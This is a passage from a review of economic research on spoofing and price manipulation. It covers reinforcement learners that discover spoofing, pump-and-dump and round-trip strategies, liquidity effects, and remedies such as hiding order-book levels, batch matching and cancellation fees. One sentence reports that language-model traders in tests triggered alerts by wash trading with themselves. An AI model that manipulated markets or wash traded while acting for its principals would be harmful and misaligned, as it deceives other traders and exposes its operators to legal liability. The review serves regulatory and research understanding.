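where q is the inventory after the action and α measures how much the market maker dislikes holding inventory. A limit order that trades earns half the spread, and a market order costs half the spread.

Cartea and colleagues define spoofing as a large order on one side of the book followed at the next step by a limit order on the other side. The algorithm has to find this sequence, but the designers supply the large order and its effect on the book. In the main model, a large bid always makes the book buy-heavy at the next step.

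The price is equally likely to rise or fall whatever the state of the book, so this model lacks the price trend that produced almost all the profit in the 2020 model. A spoofer here can gain only by trading sooner and earning the spread more often.

### Conditions that a regulator could test

The conditions for spoofing depend on how often limit orders trade. Cartea and colleagues estimated this from Nasdaq data for April 2023 by adding hypothetical orders to the back of the queue at the best price and checking whether they would have traded. The table gives the probability that such an order trades within five seconds for two of their six stocks.

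| | Sell-heavy book | Neutral book | Buy-heavy book |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cisco, offer to sell | 6.7% | 10.1% | 17.7% |
| Cisco, bid | 18.5% | 10.3% | 7.1% |
| Amazon, offer to sell | 41.6% | 46.5% | 56.7% |
| Amazon, bid | 55.9% | 45.7% | 42.0% |

There are three conditions:

- Offers to sell trade most often in a buy-heavy book and least often in a sell-heavy one, and the reverse holds for bids.
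- In a buy-heavy book, offers to sell trade more often than bids.
- In a sell-heavy book, bids trade more often than offers to sell.

If all three conditions hold, spoofing is optimal for some range of α, for example when a market maker has shares to sell in a sell-heavy book. All six stocks met the conditions, whether the market maker acted every five seconds, every second or every half second.

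These conditions are easy to meet because they require little more than that orders on the crowded side of the book wait longer, which is probably true wherever traders respond to order-book imbalance. They don't establish whether any real market maker has a suitable α. Spoofing may also occur in a market that doesn't meet them, because they are sufficient but not necessary.

The theorem also assumes that the algorithm finds the optimal policy, so it doesn't show whether a particular algorithm would find it. For a single market maker, Cartea and colleagues calculated the optimal policy directly from the estimated probabilities, much as Martínez-Miranda and colleagues did for their grid.

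### Why tolerance of inventory risk increases spoofing

Suppose a market maker holds two units of Cisco in a book that would stay sell-heavy for the next ten seconds. It can offer a unit for sale in each of two five-second steps, or it can place a large bid in the first step and offer a unit for sale in the second. The published probabilities give these averages:

| | Two honest offers | Large bid, then an offer |
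|---|---|---|
| Units sold | 0.13 | 0.18 |
| Units bought | 0 | 0.19 |
| Spread earned | 0.07 cents | 0.18 cents |
| Inventory penalty | 7.40α | 9.26α |

The spoof earns about 0.11 cents more but adds 1.85α to the penalty, so it is better only if α is below about 0.06 cents. The full model also includes later steps, which would change this threshold but not the reason for it, which is that a false bid may trade and leave the market maker further from its preferred inventory of zero. A cautious market maker avoids that risk by making an honest offer, and a very cautious one sells immediately with a market order.

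Cartea and colleagues prove that above a threshold α the algorithm never spoofs when it has inventory to reduce. A narrower spread shrinks the range of α for which spoofing is optimal, because limit orders earn less and market orders cost less. They also solved a version with only 30 steps, since many market makers close their positions before the end of the day. Spoofing could still occur at every step, mostly when inventory was close to zero.

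In the Cisco example, the spoof barely changes the average holding, because the market maker buys slightly more than it sells. Most of the spoof's advantage comes from earning half the spread on the "false" bid. This fits the paper's surprising result that, for a market maker with two units of Amazon in a sell-heavy book, spoofing was optimal only where it preferred the large bid to trade. For Cisco, the market maker preferred a trade at low values of α, but over a range of higher values it spoofed and preferred the bid not to trade.

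A trader who wants an order to trade does not fit the American definition of spoofing, which requires an intent to cancel. In *Information-based models in centralised and decentralised exchanges*, which presents a later version of the model, García Arenas (2025) calls both cases quote-based manipulation and reserves "spoofing" for the case in which the trader prefers the large order not to trade. By that definition, the Amazon example is not spoofing. It is also hard to distinguish from ordinary market making, which means buying at the bid and selling at the ask. The main difference is the size of the bid, and a larger bid costs nothing extra in this model.

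### Large orders at almost no risk

At average queue lengths, making a neutral order book buy-heavy would take a bid for about 2,000 shares in Cisco and about 600 in Amazon. But the model assumes that at most one unit of a large order can trade. Cartea and colleagues justify this by noting that few sell market orders arrive when the book is buy-heavy.

The assumption is doubtful for Amazon at five-second intervals. About 1,150 shares change hands in an average five seconds, nearly twice the 600 shares in the false bid, so a substantial part of the bid could trade. Since the penalty grows with the square of the inventory, such a fill would incur a very large penalty. García Arenas later let more than one unit of the large order trade and still found that manipulation could be optimal, but his two-unit example is much smaller than a 600-share bid.

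Leaving out the price trend may matter too. García Arenas argues that manipulation would be more common if false orders moved prices, because round trips would earn more. But buying in a sell-heavy book is risky. In the 2020 model's Intel data, prices in such books fell twice as often as they rose. For the round trip to be as profitable as the model assumes, a large bid would have to stop that decline as well as attract buyers.

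Cartea and colleagues also modelled uncertain liquidity by letting a large order sometimes fail to tilt the book. For most stocks, their conditions for spoofing to be optimal still held with failure rates of up to 20–50%, depending on the stock. For Cisco and Intel, the limit was only 4–20%, depending on the interval between decisions. But this test is stricter than necessary, because it requires a false bid to improve the chances of a buy-heavy book even when the book is already buy-heavy and a spoofer would have no reason to place one. Spoofing could therefore remain optimal at higher failure rates.

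### When two market makers learn together

Cartea and colleagues then put two market makers in the same market, one with an α ten times as high as the other's. Each could see the state of the book and its own inventory but not its rival's, and they could not communicate. If both placed large orders on opposite sides, the orders offset each other.

Each market maker started with the policy that would be optimal if it were alone. Both then continued learning by Q-learning until neither policy had changed for 100,000 steps. The table shows the average number of spoofing sequences for Cisco in 50 one-second steps.

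| Starting inventory | Market maker | Alone | Together, before further learning | Together, after further learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both zero | Cautious | 33.0 | 37.1 | 20.1 |
| Both zero | Tolerant | 36.5 | 37.1 | 36.5 |
| Both four units | Cautious | 13.9 | 14.7 | 0.0 |
| Both four units | Tolerant | 11.6 | 12.6 | 13.0 |
| Four units long | Cautious | 13.7 | 21.3 | 0.0 |
| Four units short | Tolerant | 10.4 | 18.5 | 10.8 |

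Cartea and colleagues conclude that the learners can coordinate their spoofing. Sometimes both exploit the imbalance that the other creates, and sometimes one leaves the spoofing to its rival. The table supports the second claim, since the cautious market maker stops spoofing when both start with inventory, while the tolerant one continues. The cautious one can then trade honestly in an order book that its rival has tilted, and a regulator would find nothing to object to in its own orders.

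The evidence that learning together increases spoofing is weaker. Cartea and colleagues report an increase when both market makers start with no inventory, but their figures for market makers trading alone seem to be in a different order from the column headings. If the headings are right, the cautious market maker, trading alone with four units of Cisco, spoofs 13.7 times in one column and 11.6 times in another, although its situation is the same in both. The figures make sense if they list all three starting positions for the cautious market maker and then all three for the tolerant one, as in the table above. In that order, total spoofing in Cisco from zero inventory falls from about 69 sequences to 57 when the two learn together. It also falls for Amazon, and for both stocks at the other two intervals.

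There is no comparison with a Q-learner trading alone, so some of the fall may come from the learning method rather than the rival. At one-second intervals, a Cisco limit order trades only 1–4% of the time, which makes the value of each action hard to estimate. The learners also began with policies that included spoofing and learned when to leave it to someone else, whereas Byrd's agent had to discover spoofing.

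### Trend followers and benchmarks

The remaining studies do not involve spoofing. In 2020, Mizuta used a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly combines and alters the strategies that have performed best. According to *Can Reinforcement Learning Efficiently Discover Price Manipulation?*, the algorithm discovered a pump and dump in an artificial market without being given the strategy. This was possible because the designer had included trend-following traders, who bought after the algorithm's own purchases had raised the price.

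Manipulation can also pay through contracts outside the market. A financial benchmark is a reference price, often calculated from recent trades, that determines payments on other contracts. Suppose a trader loses $1,000 by buying at inflated prices while the benchmark is being set, but holds contracts that pay $5,000 more as a result. An algorithm would have a reason to make these trades only if its reward included the outside contracts, because the $1,000 loss would discourage them if a firm rewarded it for trading profit alone. Barr, Rauterberg, Shearer and Wellman have studied benchmark manipulation with deep reinforcement learning, which uses a neural network instead of a table of values.

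### Profitable round trips

In *Can Reinforcement Learning Efficiently Discover Price Manipulation?*, published in July 2026, Tsaknaki, Macrì and Lillo removed the other traders and replaced them with a formula. Buying v units raises the price permanently by

θ · v^δ

and selling v units lowers it by the same amount. The trader also pays a temporary cost that grows with the size of each trade. With δ at 0.1, as in the experiment, the size of a trade has little effect on how far the price moves. Twenty purchases of one unit raise the price by 20θ in total, but a single sale of 20 units lowers it by only 1.35θ. A trader can therefore push the price up with many small purchases and sell everything at once. If δ were 1, the sale would lower the price by 20θ and the trick would not work.

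The learner's only inputs were its inventory, the time and the price. It trained for 500 episodes of 21 steps and had to finish each episode with no inventory. It learned to buy for 20 steps and sell everything at the last step.

Tsaknaki and colleagues compared it with a more conventional method, which was given the correct formula but estimated θ, δ and the temporary cost from past trades, and with the best strategy they could calculate from the true values. The table gives average profits over 1,000 test runs, in ten-thousandths of a unit of money. For the two estimated methods, the averages also cover 100 repetitions of the estimation.

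| Method | Low volatility | Intermediate volatility | High volatility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calculated from the true values | 23 | 25 | 48 |
| Learner, 500 episodes | 5 | 5 | 11 |
| Estimated from 500 past orders | −1,071 | −2,562 | −5,942 |
| Estimated from 5,000 past orders | 13 | 1 | −4,082 |

The learner's profit was statistically significant at low and intermediate volatility. At low volatility the model-based method earned more, but only with ten times as much data. With 500 past orders, the model-based method lost heavily at every volatility level, because errors in its estimates led it to trade far too much in the wrong pattern.

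No method made a statistically significant profit at high volatility. The strategy calculated from the true values has the same expected profit at any volatility, but random price changes kept the test from detecting it. The same may be true of the learner. The standard deviation of its profit rises almost exactly in proportion to volatility, as it would if the learner had learned to trade the same amounts each time. In that case, its expected profit would still be about 5, but distinguishing it from zero would take around 30,000 runs. High volatility may therefore do more to keep a firm from noticing that its algorithm manipulates prices than to prevent the manipulation.

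The learner earned about a fifth as much as the best calculated strategy. By the paper's formula, a trader that buys equal amounts for 20 steps and then sells everything at once can expect to earn at most about 5.1, so the learner earned nearly as much as that pattern allows.

It is less clear that the learner found the pattern by working out its effect on the price. The printed reward is

S · v − κv²

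where S is the price, v is positive for a purchase and κ sets the temporary cost. This counts the price of a purchase as income, the opposite of the cash flow used to measure profit. When the researchers reversed the sign of the first term, the learner sold first and bought everything back at the end, which is an equally manipulative round trip. Its opening trades thus went in whichever direction the reward paid for immediately, and the requirement to finish with no inventory forced the opposite trade at the end. The experiment shows that a learner can settle into profitable manipulation, but part of the pattern came from the reward and the rules.

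### Repeated cycles under square-root price impact

In *Square-Root Price Impact Is Necessary for Endogenous Manipulation Cycles in Learning-Agent Markets*, Zhou, Chen and Wei (2026) trained one institution in a market with 20,000 small investors who tend to buy after prices rise. The institution starts with enough money to buy a quarter of the freely traded shares at the initial price. Prices move with the square root of net demand, so four times as much demand moves the price only twice as far.

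A small neural network decides how much the institution buys and sells each day. An evolutionary algorithm tested thousands of versions of the network and kept adjusting it towards those with the highest portfolio return after 2,000 trading days. The resulting strategy repeated a cycle of about 222 days:

1. Buy aggressively for about 26 days.
2. Buy and sell at the same time for about 38 days, which pushes up the price.
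3. Sell gradually over about 130 days.
4. Wait about 28 days for the price to recover.

The average return was 37.7% over 20 test runs. Buying and holding lost 33.4%, because the institution's purchases raised the price only temporarily. Simple rules based on recent returns made small losses.

The designers supplied much of this strategy. Its second stage is wash trading, or trading with oneself, which the model assumes raises the price. The original training also included a bonus for completing cycles, although the main text describes the reward as the final return. Neither the assumption nor the bonus seems essential to the profit. When Zhou and colleagues removed the effect of wash trading on the price, the same network earned slightly more. When they trained a new network without the bonus, it completed 6–11 cycles and also earned more.

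Language-model traders have also wash traded in tests. When Nandi and colleagues (November 2026) gave models legitimate tasks, the models triggered alerts only by trading with themselves.

It is less clear who loses the money the institution makes. Zhou and colleagues attribute the cycles partly to the small investors' herding, but in their calibrated market the institution's demand is about 140 times as large as the effective demand from herding, and in a simplified version of the model the cycles continue without these investors. The profit therefore probably depends mainly on the price formula, which lets the institution trade with counterparties that never learn and never run out of money.

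The claim that square-root impact is necessary also comes from the simplified version, where replacing it with linear impact eliminates the sustained cycles. This does not show that manipulation would be unprofitable under linear impact, because even an institution with too little capital for sustained cycles learned a profitable strategy. The paper is also inconsistent about the small investors. According to the abstract, linear impact makes a market without the institution stable, but according to the main text, it can make such a market unstable.

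### Speculators that plan together

Dou, Goldstein and Ji study several learning speculators at once. In earlier work, which Goldstein (2026) summarises, their algorithms learned to trade less aggressively against one another and made higher profits than competition would allow. When prices contained little noise, the algorithms used price movements as a trigger for punishing a rival that traded too much. When prices were noisy, they abandoned aggressive strategies too quickly after bad results and ended up trading cautiously without any threat of punishment. Both behaviours made markets less liquid and prices less informative, but neither involved spoofing or pushing the price in a chosen direction.

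Their newer algorithms plan for how today's trades will change tomorrow's opportunities. Luohan Academy's *Financial Market Fragility in the Era of AI Planning* describes a market with a few well-informed speculators, trend-following investors who buy after prices rise and sell after they fall, and arbitrageurs with limited means to correct mispricing. The speculators can profit by buying together until the trend-following investors follow, then selling to them, or by doing the reverse and pushing the price too low. Goldstein reports that the planning algorithms learn to coordinate on price paths that benefit them.

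This is a pump and dump on a larger scale, and it exploits the same kind of trader as Mizuta's algorithm did. Knowledge at Wharton's *How AI Planning Could Create Financial Market Fragility* (2026) also presents these traders as the target of the manipulation. The scheme also depends on arbitrageurs having limited money, because otherwise they could sell as soon as the price rose too far and prevent the bubble from forming.

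Having several learners also makes testing harder. Goldstein (2026), in *AI Trading in Financial Markets*, argues that analysing each algorithm in isolation is not enough, because each learns in an environment made up of the others. For example, the cautious market maker in Cartea and colleagues' simulations would have spoofed if tested alone, but in a market with a more tolerant rival it learned to place fewer false orders or none.

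## How market liquidity changes the gain from spoofing

Spoofing is profitable only if false orders move prices or attract trades, and liquidity affects both. In simulations, a lone spoofer earns less in a liquid market. In the equilibrium model of Williams and Skrzypacz, spoofing is most common at intermediate liquidity. These results are compatible because the first concerns how much one spoofer could earn, while the second concerns how many traders choose to spoof. But they also use different concepts of liquidity, so neither supports a general rule that liquid markets are safe from spoofing.

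### A market maker controls the liquidity

In *The Effect of Liquidity on the Spoofability of Financial Markets*, Gu, Wang and colleagues (2024) simulated a market with 24 ordinary traders, a market maker and a spoofer. Twelve of the ordinary traders ignore the order book, and the other twelve use recent orders and trades to estimate how likely a bid or offer at each price is to trade. The market maker keeps a ladder of eight bids and eight offers around the asset's estimated value. Gu and colleagues varied the market maker's spread and the distance between its orders, but not how often it updates them.

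The spoofer returns every 50 time steps on average. Each time it places a false bid for 200 units one tick below the best bid, and a genuine offer to sell one unit. The three versions of the spoofer differ only in the price of the genuine offer:

- The baseline version asks one tick more than the asset's estimated value.
- The tuned version adds a fixed margin, which the researchers chose for each market by trying values up to 200 ticks.
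- The learned version uses reinforcement learning to choose a new margin each time.

The learner must place a false bid of fixed size, so the experiment measures what spoofing earns in different markets. Unlike Byrd's experiment, it does not test whether an agent discovers spoofing.

All three versions made money at every level of liquidity. The tuned and learned spoofers earned much more in illiquid markets, where they could charge a higher price. The table shows the tuned spoofer's best margin, in ticks.

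| Market maker's spread | Orders 10 ticks apart | Orders 50 ticks apart | Orders 100 ticks apart |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 ticks | 10 | 40 | 100 |
| 64 ticks | 40 | 80 | 110 |
| 256 ticks | 100 | 110 | 140 |

Gu and colleagues distinguish two regimes. In the three most liquid markets, at the top left of the table, the tuned spoofer sells often at a small profit. In the other six, it sells about 1.5 fewer units per run, at a larger profit. They suggest that spoofers switch between the two regimes at a critical level of liquidity, but the best margin rises fairly gradually across the nine markets, so the switch may not be sharp.

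The tuned and learned spoofers generally reduced the profits of traders who read the order book. Traders who ignored it gained, because the book readers' higher bids were more likely to meet their asking prices. The baseline spoofer usually left even the book readers better off, because it sold to them cheaply.

### How much of the profit comes from the false bid?

The experiment does not compare the spoofer with a seller who places the same genuine offers but no false bid. Such a seller could also charge more where the market maker provides little competition, so part of the extra profit in illiquid markets may not come from deception.

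Wang and colleagues compared trading with and without spoofing in their earlier simulations. Their trader bought one unit cheaply, waited, and sold it to a bidder who offered more than the asset's average value. In some runs, it also spoofed while it waited.

| Market | Profit without spoofing | Profit with spoofing | Gain from spoofing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 28 ordinary traders | 201.8 | 206.1 | 4.3 |
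| 65 ordinary traders | 46.3 | 50.5 | 4.2 |

The trader earned four times as much in the smaller market, but spoofing added almost the same amount in both. False bids raised prices more in the smaller market, but the trader probably didn't benefit from this because it accepted any bid above the average value instead of waiting for a better one.

In Gu and colleagues' simulations, the best evidence that false bids work better in illiquid markets comes from prices and the book readers' losses. Under the tuned and learned spoofers, prices rose substantially in the least liquid market and hardly at all in the most liquid one. An additional honest seller would have made buying cheaper, so the book readers' losses must come from the false bids.

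### Why the market maker's orders weaken a false bid

The book readers in both simulations choose the bid that maximises

(value of the unit − bid) × estimated probability that the bid trades.

They estimate that probability from the orders in their memory. They compare the orders that suggest a bid at a given price would succeed with the unfilled bids at that price or higher. In Gu and colleagues' version, an unfilled unit counts as one rejection once it has waited 500 steps, and before then as a fraction of one in proportion to its wait. A false bid for 200 units that has waited 50 steps therefore counts as 20 rejections.

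Suppose a buyer values a unit at 110, the best bid is 101, and the buyer remembers four orders that suggest a bid of 100 would succeed and one that suggests it would fail. The buyer therefore estimates an 80% chance of success, which gives a bid of 100 an expected gain of 8. A bid of 102 has a 90% chance of success and an expected gain of 7.2. A spoofer then places a false bid for 200 units at 100. After 50 steps, the buyer's estimated chance of success at 100 has fallen to 4/25, or 16%. The expected gain from bidding 100 is then only 1.6, so the buyer bids 102.

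A market maker with many offers near the asset's true value weakens this effect. Its offers count as evidence that a modest bid can succeed, and when they go unfilled, sellers who read the order book ask for less. The offers also compete with the spoofer's genuine offer, because buyers take the cheapest units first. The spoofer then has to lower its price, and its cheaper offer counteracts the false bid just as the market maker's offers do.

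This protection depends on a market maker that observes the asset's true value and sets its prices from it, so false orders can't mislead it. A real market maker has to infer the value partly from other traders' orders. If a false bid led it to raise its prices, adding more of its orders would help much less.

### How often the spoofer can act

Gu and colleagues also compared their tuned spoofer with a slower one that returns every 167 steps on average. The tuned spoofer earned 34.5% more in the most liquid market but only 12.6% more in the least liquid. In liquid markets the profit comes from many small sales, which require frequent new offers. Profits were much smaller in the liquid markets, however, so the larger percentage doesn't show that speed added more profit there.

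The slower spoofer's false bids also traded more often, especially in illiquid markets. In a liquid market, the market maker keeps replacing the bids ahead of the false one, which helps keep it from trading. A spoofer that cannot update its bid quickly has less of this protection when the market is illiquid.

Both simulations understate the risk that a spoofer's false bid is filled. All other traders trade one unit at a time, so nobody can sell 50 or 100 units into a false bid at once. Wang and colleagues also assume that their spoofer reacts fast enough that its false bids are never filled. A large sale would reach deeper into a thin book, so the omitted risk is probably greatest in thin markets, where simulated spoofing looks most profitable.

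### Traders who can stop reading the book

Gu and colleagues fixed the number of traders who read the order book at twelve. Wang and colleagues instead let traders choose among eleven strategies, four of which use the order book, and searched for approximate equilibria in which no trader would gain by switching. They compared markets with 28 traders, which had an average of 12 units waiting on each side of the book, to markets with 65 traders, which had an average of 30. They also varied how much the asset's value fluctuated and how accurately traders could observe it.

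Without a spoofer, at least some traders read the order book in most of these markets. The main exceptions were 28-trader markets in which the value fluctuated a lot and traders could observe it fairly well. Nobody read the book there, so a spoofer would have had nobody to mislead. In the corresponding 65-trader markets, 32–37% of traders read it. A busier market can be easier to spoof because its book contains more useful information, which leads more traders to read it.

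When Wang and colleagues added a spoofer and kept everyone's strategy fixed, traders who read the order book lost a combined average of 184 in the smaller markets and 238 in the larger ones. The other traders gained 19 and 40, respectively. The net losses were about 0.9% and 0.5% of all gains from trade.

Once traders could switch strategies, the share who read the order book usually fell, in one 28-trader market from 100% to 81%. In a few markets spoofing drove the share to zero, which left no traders for the spoofer to mislead. In most markets, enough traders still benefited from reading the book to keep spoofing effective.

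### Hiding the best prices

If spoofing works because traders read the order book, an exchange could limit it by hiding part of the book. Wang and colleagues tested a rule that hides the best one, two or four price levels on each side. The spoofer then has to place its false bid further from the current price, behind the highest visible bid.

The table shows the equilibria found in three markets with 64 ordinary traders and one trader who could choose whether to spoof. The gains are the midpoints of the published confidence intervals.

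| Market | Levels hidden | Probability of spoofing | Ordinary traders' total gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable value, poor information | 0 | 100% | 41,793 |
| | 1 | 0% | 41,948 |
| | 2 | 0% | 41,894 |
| | 4 | 0% or 8% | 41,672 or 41,664 |
| Moderate fluctuation and information | 0 | 100% | 41,753–41,777 |
| | 1 | 0% or 71% | 41,934–42,033 or 41,890 |
| | 2 | 90% | 41,823 |
| | 4 | 0% or 62% | 38,917 or 41,769 |
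| Large fluctuations, good information | 0 | 100% | 41,710 |
| | 1 | 0% or 100% | 41,593 or 41,192 |
| | 2 | 100% | 41,211 |
| | 4 | 0% | 39,680 |

Hiding one level helped ordinary traders in the first two markets, by about 0.3–0.7%. Wang and colleagues conclude that hiding two levels also helped, but in the second market the improvement is well within the sampling error. In the third market, any hiding made ordinary traders worse off. The value there had often changed by the time hidden orders became visible, so the information in them was out of date.

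Hiding the best prices reduces ordinary traders' gains even when it stops all spoofing. In the first market, these traders would gain about 42,225 with a fully visible book and no spoofer. Spoofing reduces this by 432, and hiding one price level reduces it by 277. A fine that stopped spoofing would therefore be better for them than hiding the best prices if enforcing it cost them less than 277.

A spoofer can try to get around the rule by pinging. It sends one-unit bids into the hidden range until a hidden bid becomes visible, then places the false bid just behind it. Wang and colleagues judged that the effort and risk of pinging generally outweighed the gain. Yet in most of the equilibria they tested, a spoofer that could make two to five attempts per time step did better than one that never pinged. Their conclusion therefore depends on how quickly a spoofer can send orders and whether anyone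 notices the pattern.

The effect of hiding the best prices also depends on false orders losing influence further from the best price. In the simulation with a visible book, spoofing just behind the best bid added 42–61 to the trader's profit, while spoofing just behind the second-best bid added only 11–17. Real markets may differ. *On Detecting Spoofing Strategies in High Frequency Trading* (Tao, Day and colleagues, 2020) studied ten stocks on the Toronto exchange and found that orders away from the best price generally had more influence on later price moves. Hiding the best prices might therefore do little to weaken false orders there.

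### Why spoofing peaks at intermediate liquidity

Williams and Skrzypacz define liquidity by the share of traders, a, who know the asset's true value. A higher a means lower liquidity, because the market maker widens the spread to protect itself against informed traders. The asset is worth either 1 or −1, and the initial spread is 2a.

As before, the gain from spoofing is a · h/(m + h), where m is the share of traders who spoof. Written out,

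h = c · (1 − S) · (1 − a²)/2.

Here c is the chance that an honest trader cancels, and S is the share of traders able to spoof. The last factor, (1 − a²)/2, is the probability that two independent traders want to trade in opposite directions. It shrinks as a rises because informed traders always agree with one another. Setting the gain equal to the expected penalty k gives

m = h · (a − k)/k,

as long as the result lies between 0 and S. The table uses the same invented values as the earlier example (c = 0.6, S = 0.3).

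| Informed traders | Initial spread | Spoofers, expected penalty 0.2 | Spoofers, expected penalty 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.4 | 0% | 0% |
| 30% | 0.6 | 10% | 0% |
| 50% | 1.0 | 24% | 4% |
| 65% | 1.3 | 27% | 8% |
| 80% | 1.6 | 23% | 8% |
| 95% | 1.9 | 8% | 3% |

Spoofing is most common when the share of informed traders is neither very low nor very high. When few traders are informed, a cancelled order reveals little, so the market maker barely changes its price. When nearly all are informed, a cancelled sell order followed by a purchase is almost certainly a spoof, so the market maker ignores the cancelled order.

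By contrast, the gain for the first spoofer in an honest market equals a, so it keeps rising as liquidity falls, much like the profit of Gu and colleagues' lone spoofer. The expected penalty needed to eliminate spoofing rises with this gain, even where few traders spoof.

Spoofing also makes markets less liquid. In a numerical example by Williams and Skrzypacz, spoofing widens the gap between the average buying and selling prices from 1.08 to 1.19 when the asset's value is high. Finding more spoofing in illiquid markets would therefore not prove that low liquidity encourages spoofing.

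### Depth can work either way

Tao and colleagues measure liquidity by depth, the number of shares waiting at each price. In their model, a buyer of H shares can place a false sell order, wait for the price to fall and then buy. If sell orders make up at least half of the weighted volume in the book, spoofing at a given price level is profitable when

2 · μ · b(1 − b) · w > Q + ν · d/H.

The left side measures how strongly false shares lower the price. It depends on the average price move in a completely one-sided book (μ, in ticks), the buy orders' share of the volume (b) and the influence of orders at that level (w). The right side measures the cost of accidental fills. Q is the probability that a market order goes past the false order, ν is how many ticks past it goes on average, and d is the depth.

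For example, with a balanced book (b = 0.5), μ = 1 and w = 0.2, the left side is 0.10. The buyer wants 1,000 shares.

| Depth at each price | Q | ν | Right side | Does spoofing pay? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 shares | 0.05 | 0.04 | 0.09 | Yes |
| 2,000 shares | 0.05 | 0.04 | 0.13 | No |
| 2,000 shares | 0.025 | 0.02 | 0.065 | Yes |

Doubling the order book's depth makes spoofing unprofitable if nothing else changes. But market orders don't reach as far into a deeper book, so the false order is less likely to trade, and spoofing can become profitable again. So Tao and colleagues call their results on depth inconclusive.

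In their model, spoofing is more attractive when the buyer's order is large compared with the book, when prices respond strongly to imbalance, and when buy and sell orders are evenly balanced. Fabre and Challet point out that the model uses only a snapshot of the book, not the preceding flow of orders.

### Why the predictions differ

| Study | What makes a market liquid | Who or what reacts to false orders | Do others allow for spoofing? |
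|---|---|---|---|
| Gu and colleagues | The market maker's orders are close to the true value and to one another | Twelve traders who always read the book | No |
| Wang and colleagues | More traders and more waiting orders | Book readers | Yes, by changing strategy |
| Williams and Skrzypacz | Fewer informed traders | The market maker | Yes, in its prices |
| Tao and colleagues | More shares at each price | The price, by a fixed rule | No |

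The most important difference between the two models is probably the market maker's role. In Gu and colleagues' market, the market maker supplies liquidity and is immune to spoofing, so more liquidity automatically means more orders that a spoofer cannot influence. In Williams and Skrzypacz's model, the spoofer tries to mislead the market maker. Real market makers can probably be misled to some extent, so Gu and colleagues' results apply better to markets where traders have good information about value from outside the order book.

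The studies also differ in what they hold fixed. Gu and colleagues always use one spoofer and twelve traders who read the order book. In practice, an illiquid market might attract more spoofers until its traders stopped trusting the book.

### Three ways to make spoofing less profitable

Gu and colleagues suggest that adequate liquidity could defend against spoofing. However, someone would have to supply it, and they do not report whether their market maker made or lost money. Williams and Skrzypacz's model gives two more reasons for caution. Market makers update their prices by cancelling orders, and these honest cancellations make spoofers harder to detect. Between the extremes in the model, doubling the honest cancellation rate doubles the number of spoofers. Adding liquidity to a very illiquid market may also increase spoofing at first. With an expected penalty of 0.2, reducing the share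 of informed traders from 95% to 65% raises the share of spoofers from 8% to 27%.

Hiding part of the order book makes liquidity harder to see without changing it. This hurts everyone who learns from the book, even in markets without a spoofer. Wang and colleagues' results support hiding at most one price level, and only where values do not fluctuate too much.

The response to false orders can also be made less reliable. In the grid model, Martínez-Miranda and colleagues lowered the chance that a spoof would work to 0.5 or 0.1, with no downside for any trader. Wang and colleagues tested a step traders could take themselves, ignoring orders at the second-best price, where the simulated spoofer places its false bids. In markets without spoofing, this left the book readers' average profits unchanged, at 649–658, whereas ignoring orders at the best price lowered their profits by about 8–10 each.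 When a spoofer was active, ignoring the level it used largely removed its effect on prices. Traders have to guess that level, although a spoofer who moves deeper into the book to avoid them also earns less in this simulation.

An exchange could instead make false orders riskier by matching orders in batches. *The Spoofing Resistance of Frequent Call Markets* (Liu, Polukarov and colleagues, 2022) compares continuous trading with a market that collects orders and matches them together every ten time steps. With 200 traders, spoofing made up 18–29% of the equilibrium strategy mix under continuous trading and none of it under batch matching. A trader who spoofed anyway in the batch market lost more than 20,000, while the others gained 5,500–6,700 each, probably because a false bid still waiting when the exchange matches the batch can trade with every seller who accepts its price. The drawback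 is that honest traders also have to wait for the next batch.

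## Charges on orders and cancellations

Batch matching makes false orders riskier. An exchange or regulator can also make them more expensive by charging for orders that do not lead to trades. Such a charge requires no proof of intent, and the trader pays it soon after cancelling.

Canada, Italy and Norway all introduced charges on orders and cancellations in 2012. In Canada and Italy, order traffic fell sharply and liquidity worsened, while in Norway liquidity hardly changed. The studies of these charges did not measure spoofing, so they cannot show whether it declined. A simple calculation suggests that a fee per order would drive out honest market makers long before it deterred a spoofer who needs only a few large orders.

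### What a fee does to a spoofer and a market maker

There are four common ways to discourage cancellation:

- A message fee charges for every instruction to place, change or cancel an order.
- An order-to-trade fee charges only for orders above a set number per completed trade.
- A cancellation tax takes a percentage of the value of a trader's orders if the trader cancels or changes too many of them.
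- A minimum resting time prevents traders from cancelling an order until it has been in the book for a set period.

Honest market makers also cancel most of their orders as they update their prices. Malinova, Park and Riordan (2013), in *Do retail traders suffer from high frequency traders?*, identified the traders that sent the most messages on the Toronto exchange. On average, each sent about 250,000 messages a day and took part in about 5,000 trades. Those 50 messages per trade could be 25 new orders, 24 cancellations and the trade itself.

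Suppose a market maker with this pattern earns 60 cents per trade before any fee. The spoofer is the seller of 200 shares from the first example, for whom spoofing was worth 38 cents more than an honest order. A spoofing attempt leads to about 2.4 cancellations on average (the two false orders and sometimes the genuine one), while an honest attempt leads to 0.6.

| Fee per cancelled order | Advantage of spoofing over an honest order | Market maker's profit per trade |
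|---|---|---|
| None | $0.38 | $0.60 |
| 1 cent | $0.36 | $0.36 |
| 2.5 cents | $0.34 | $0.00 |
| 23 cents | −$0.01 | −$4.92 |

A fee of 2.5 cents eliminates the market maker's profit, but spoofing remains the better choice until the fee reaches about 22 cents. This problem doesn't arise in the pinging model, where a cost of 4.91 ended pinging, because the cost applies only to the manipulative orders.

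A fee per cancelled share would target spoofing better, because false orders are large. If the market maker's orders are for 200 shares each, it cancels 4,800 shares per trade. A spoofing attempt cancels about 3,900 more shares than an honest one. A fee of just over a hundredth of a cent per share would stop the spoof, but it would still cut the market maker's profit by more than 80%, to about 10 cents per trade. The market maker would probably widen its spread to try to recover the loss.

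An order-to-trade fee might not affect this spoofer. A successful spoof takes three orders and produces one trade, while the Italian and Norwegian exchanges set their thresholds for the fee at 100 and 70 orders per trade. The fee is more likely to affect a spoofer who constantly moves the false orders, as Sarao allegedly did.

A minimum resting time works by adding risk instead of cost. In the example, the honest order becomes the better choice once the chance of an accidental fill rises from 2% to above 2.5%. Keeping false orders in the book for longer could easily raise it that much. But the market maker also couldn't withdraw an outdated price. If the price fell by one cent before the market maker could cancel a bid for 200 shares, a fill would cost it $2, more than it earns on three ordinary trades.

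Where algorithms learn from their own profits, message fees have one advantage because the cost can enter the reward immediately. However, Byrd's learner already paid a small cost for every message and still learned to spoof. In the Intel model, the charge that stopped spoofing was roughly $9.50 per second. A seller who replaced the false orders once a second would have to pay about that much per replacement, over 20,000 times what two messages cost in Canada.

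### Canada's message fee

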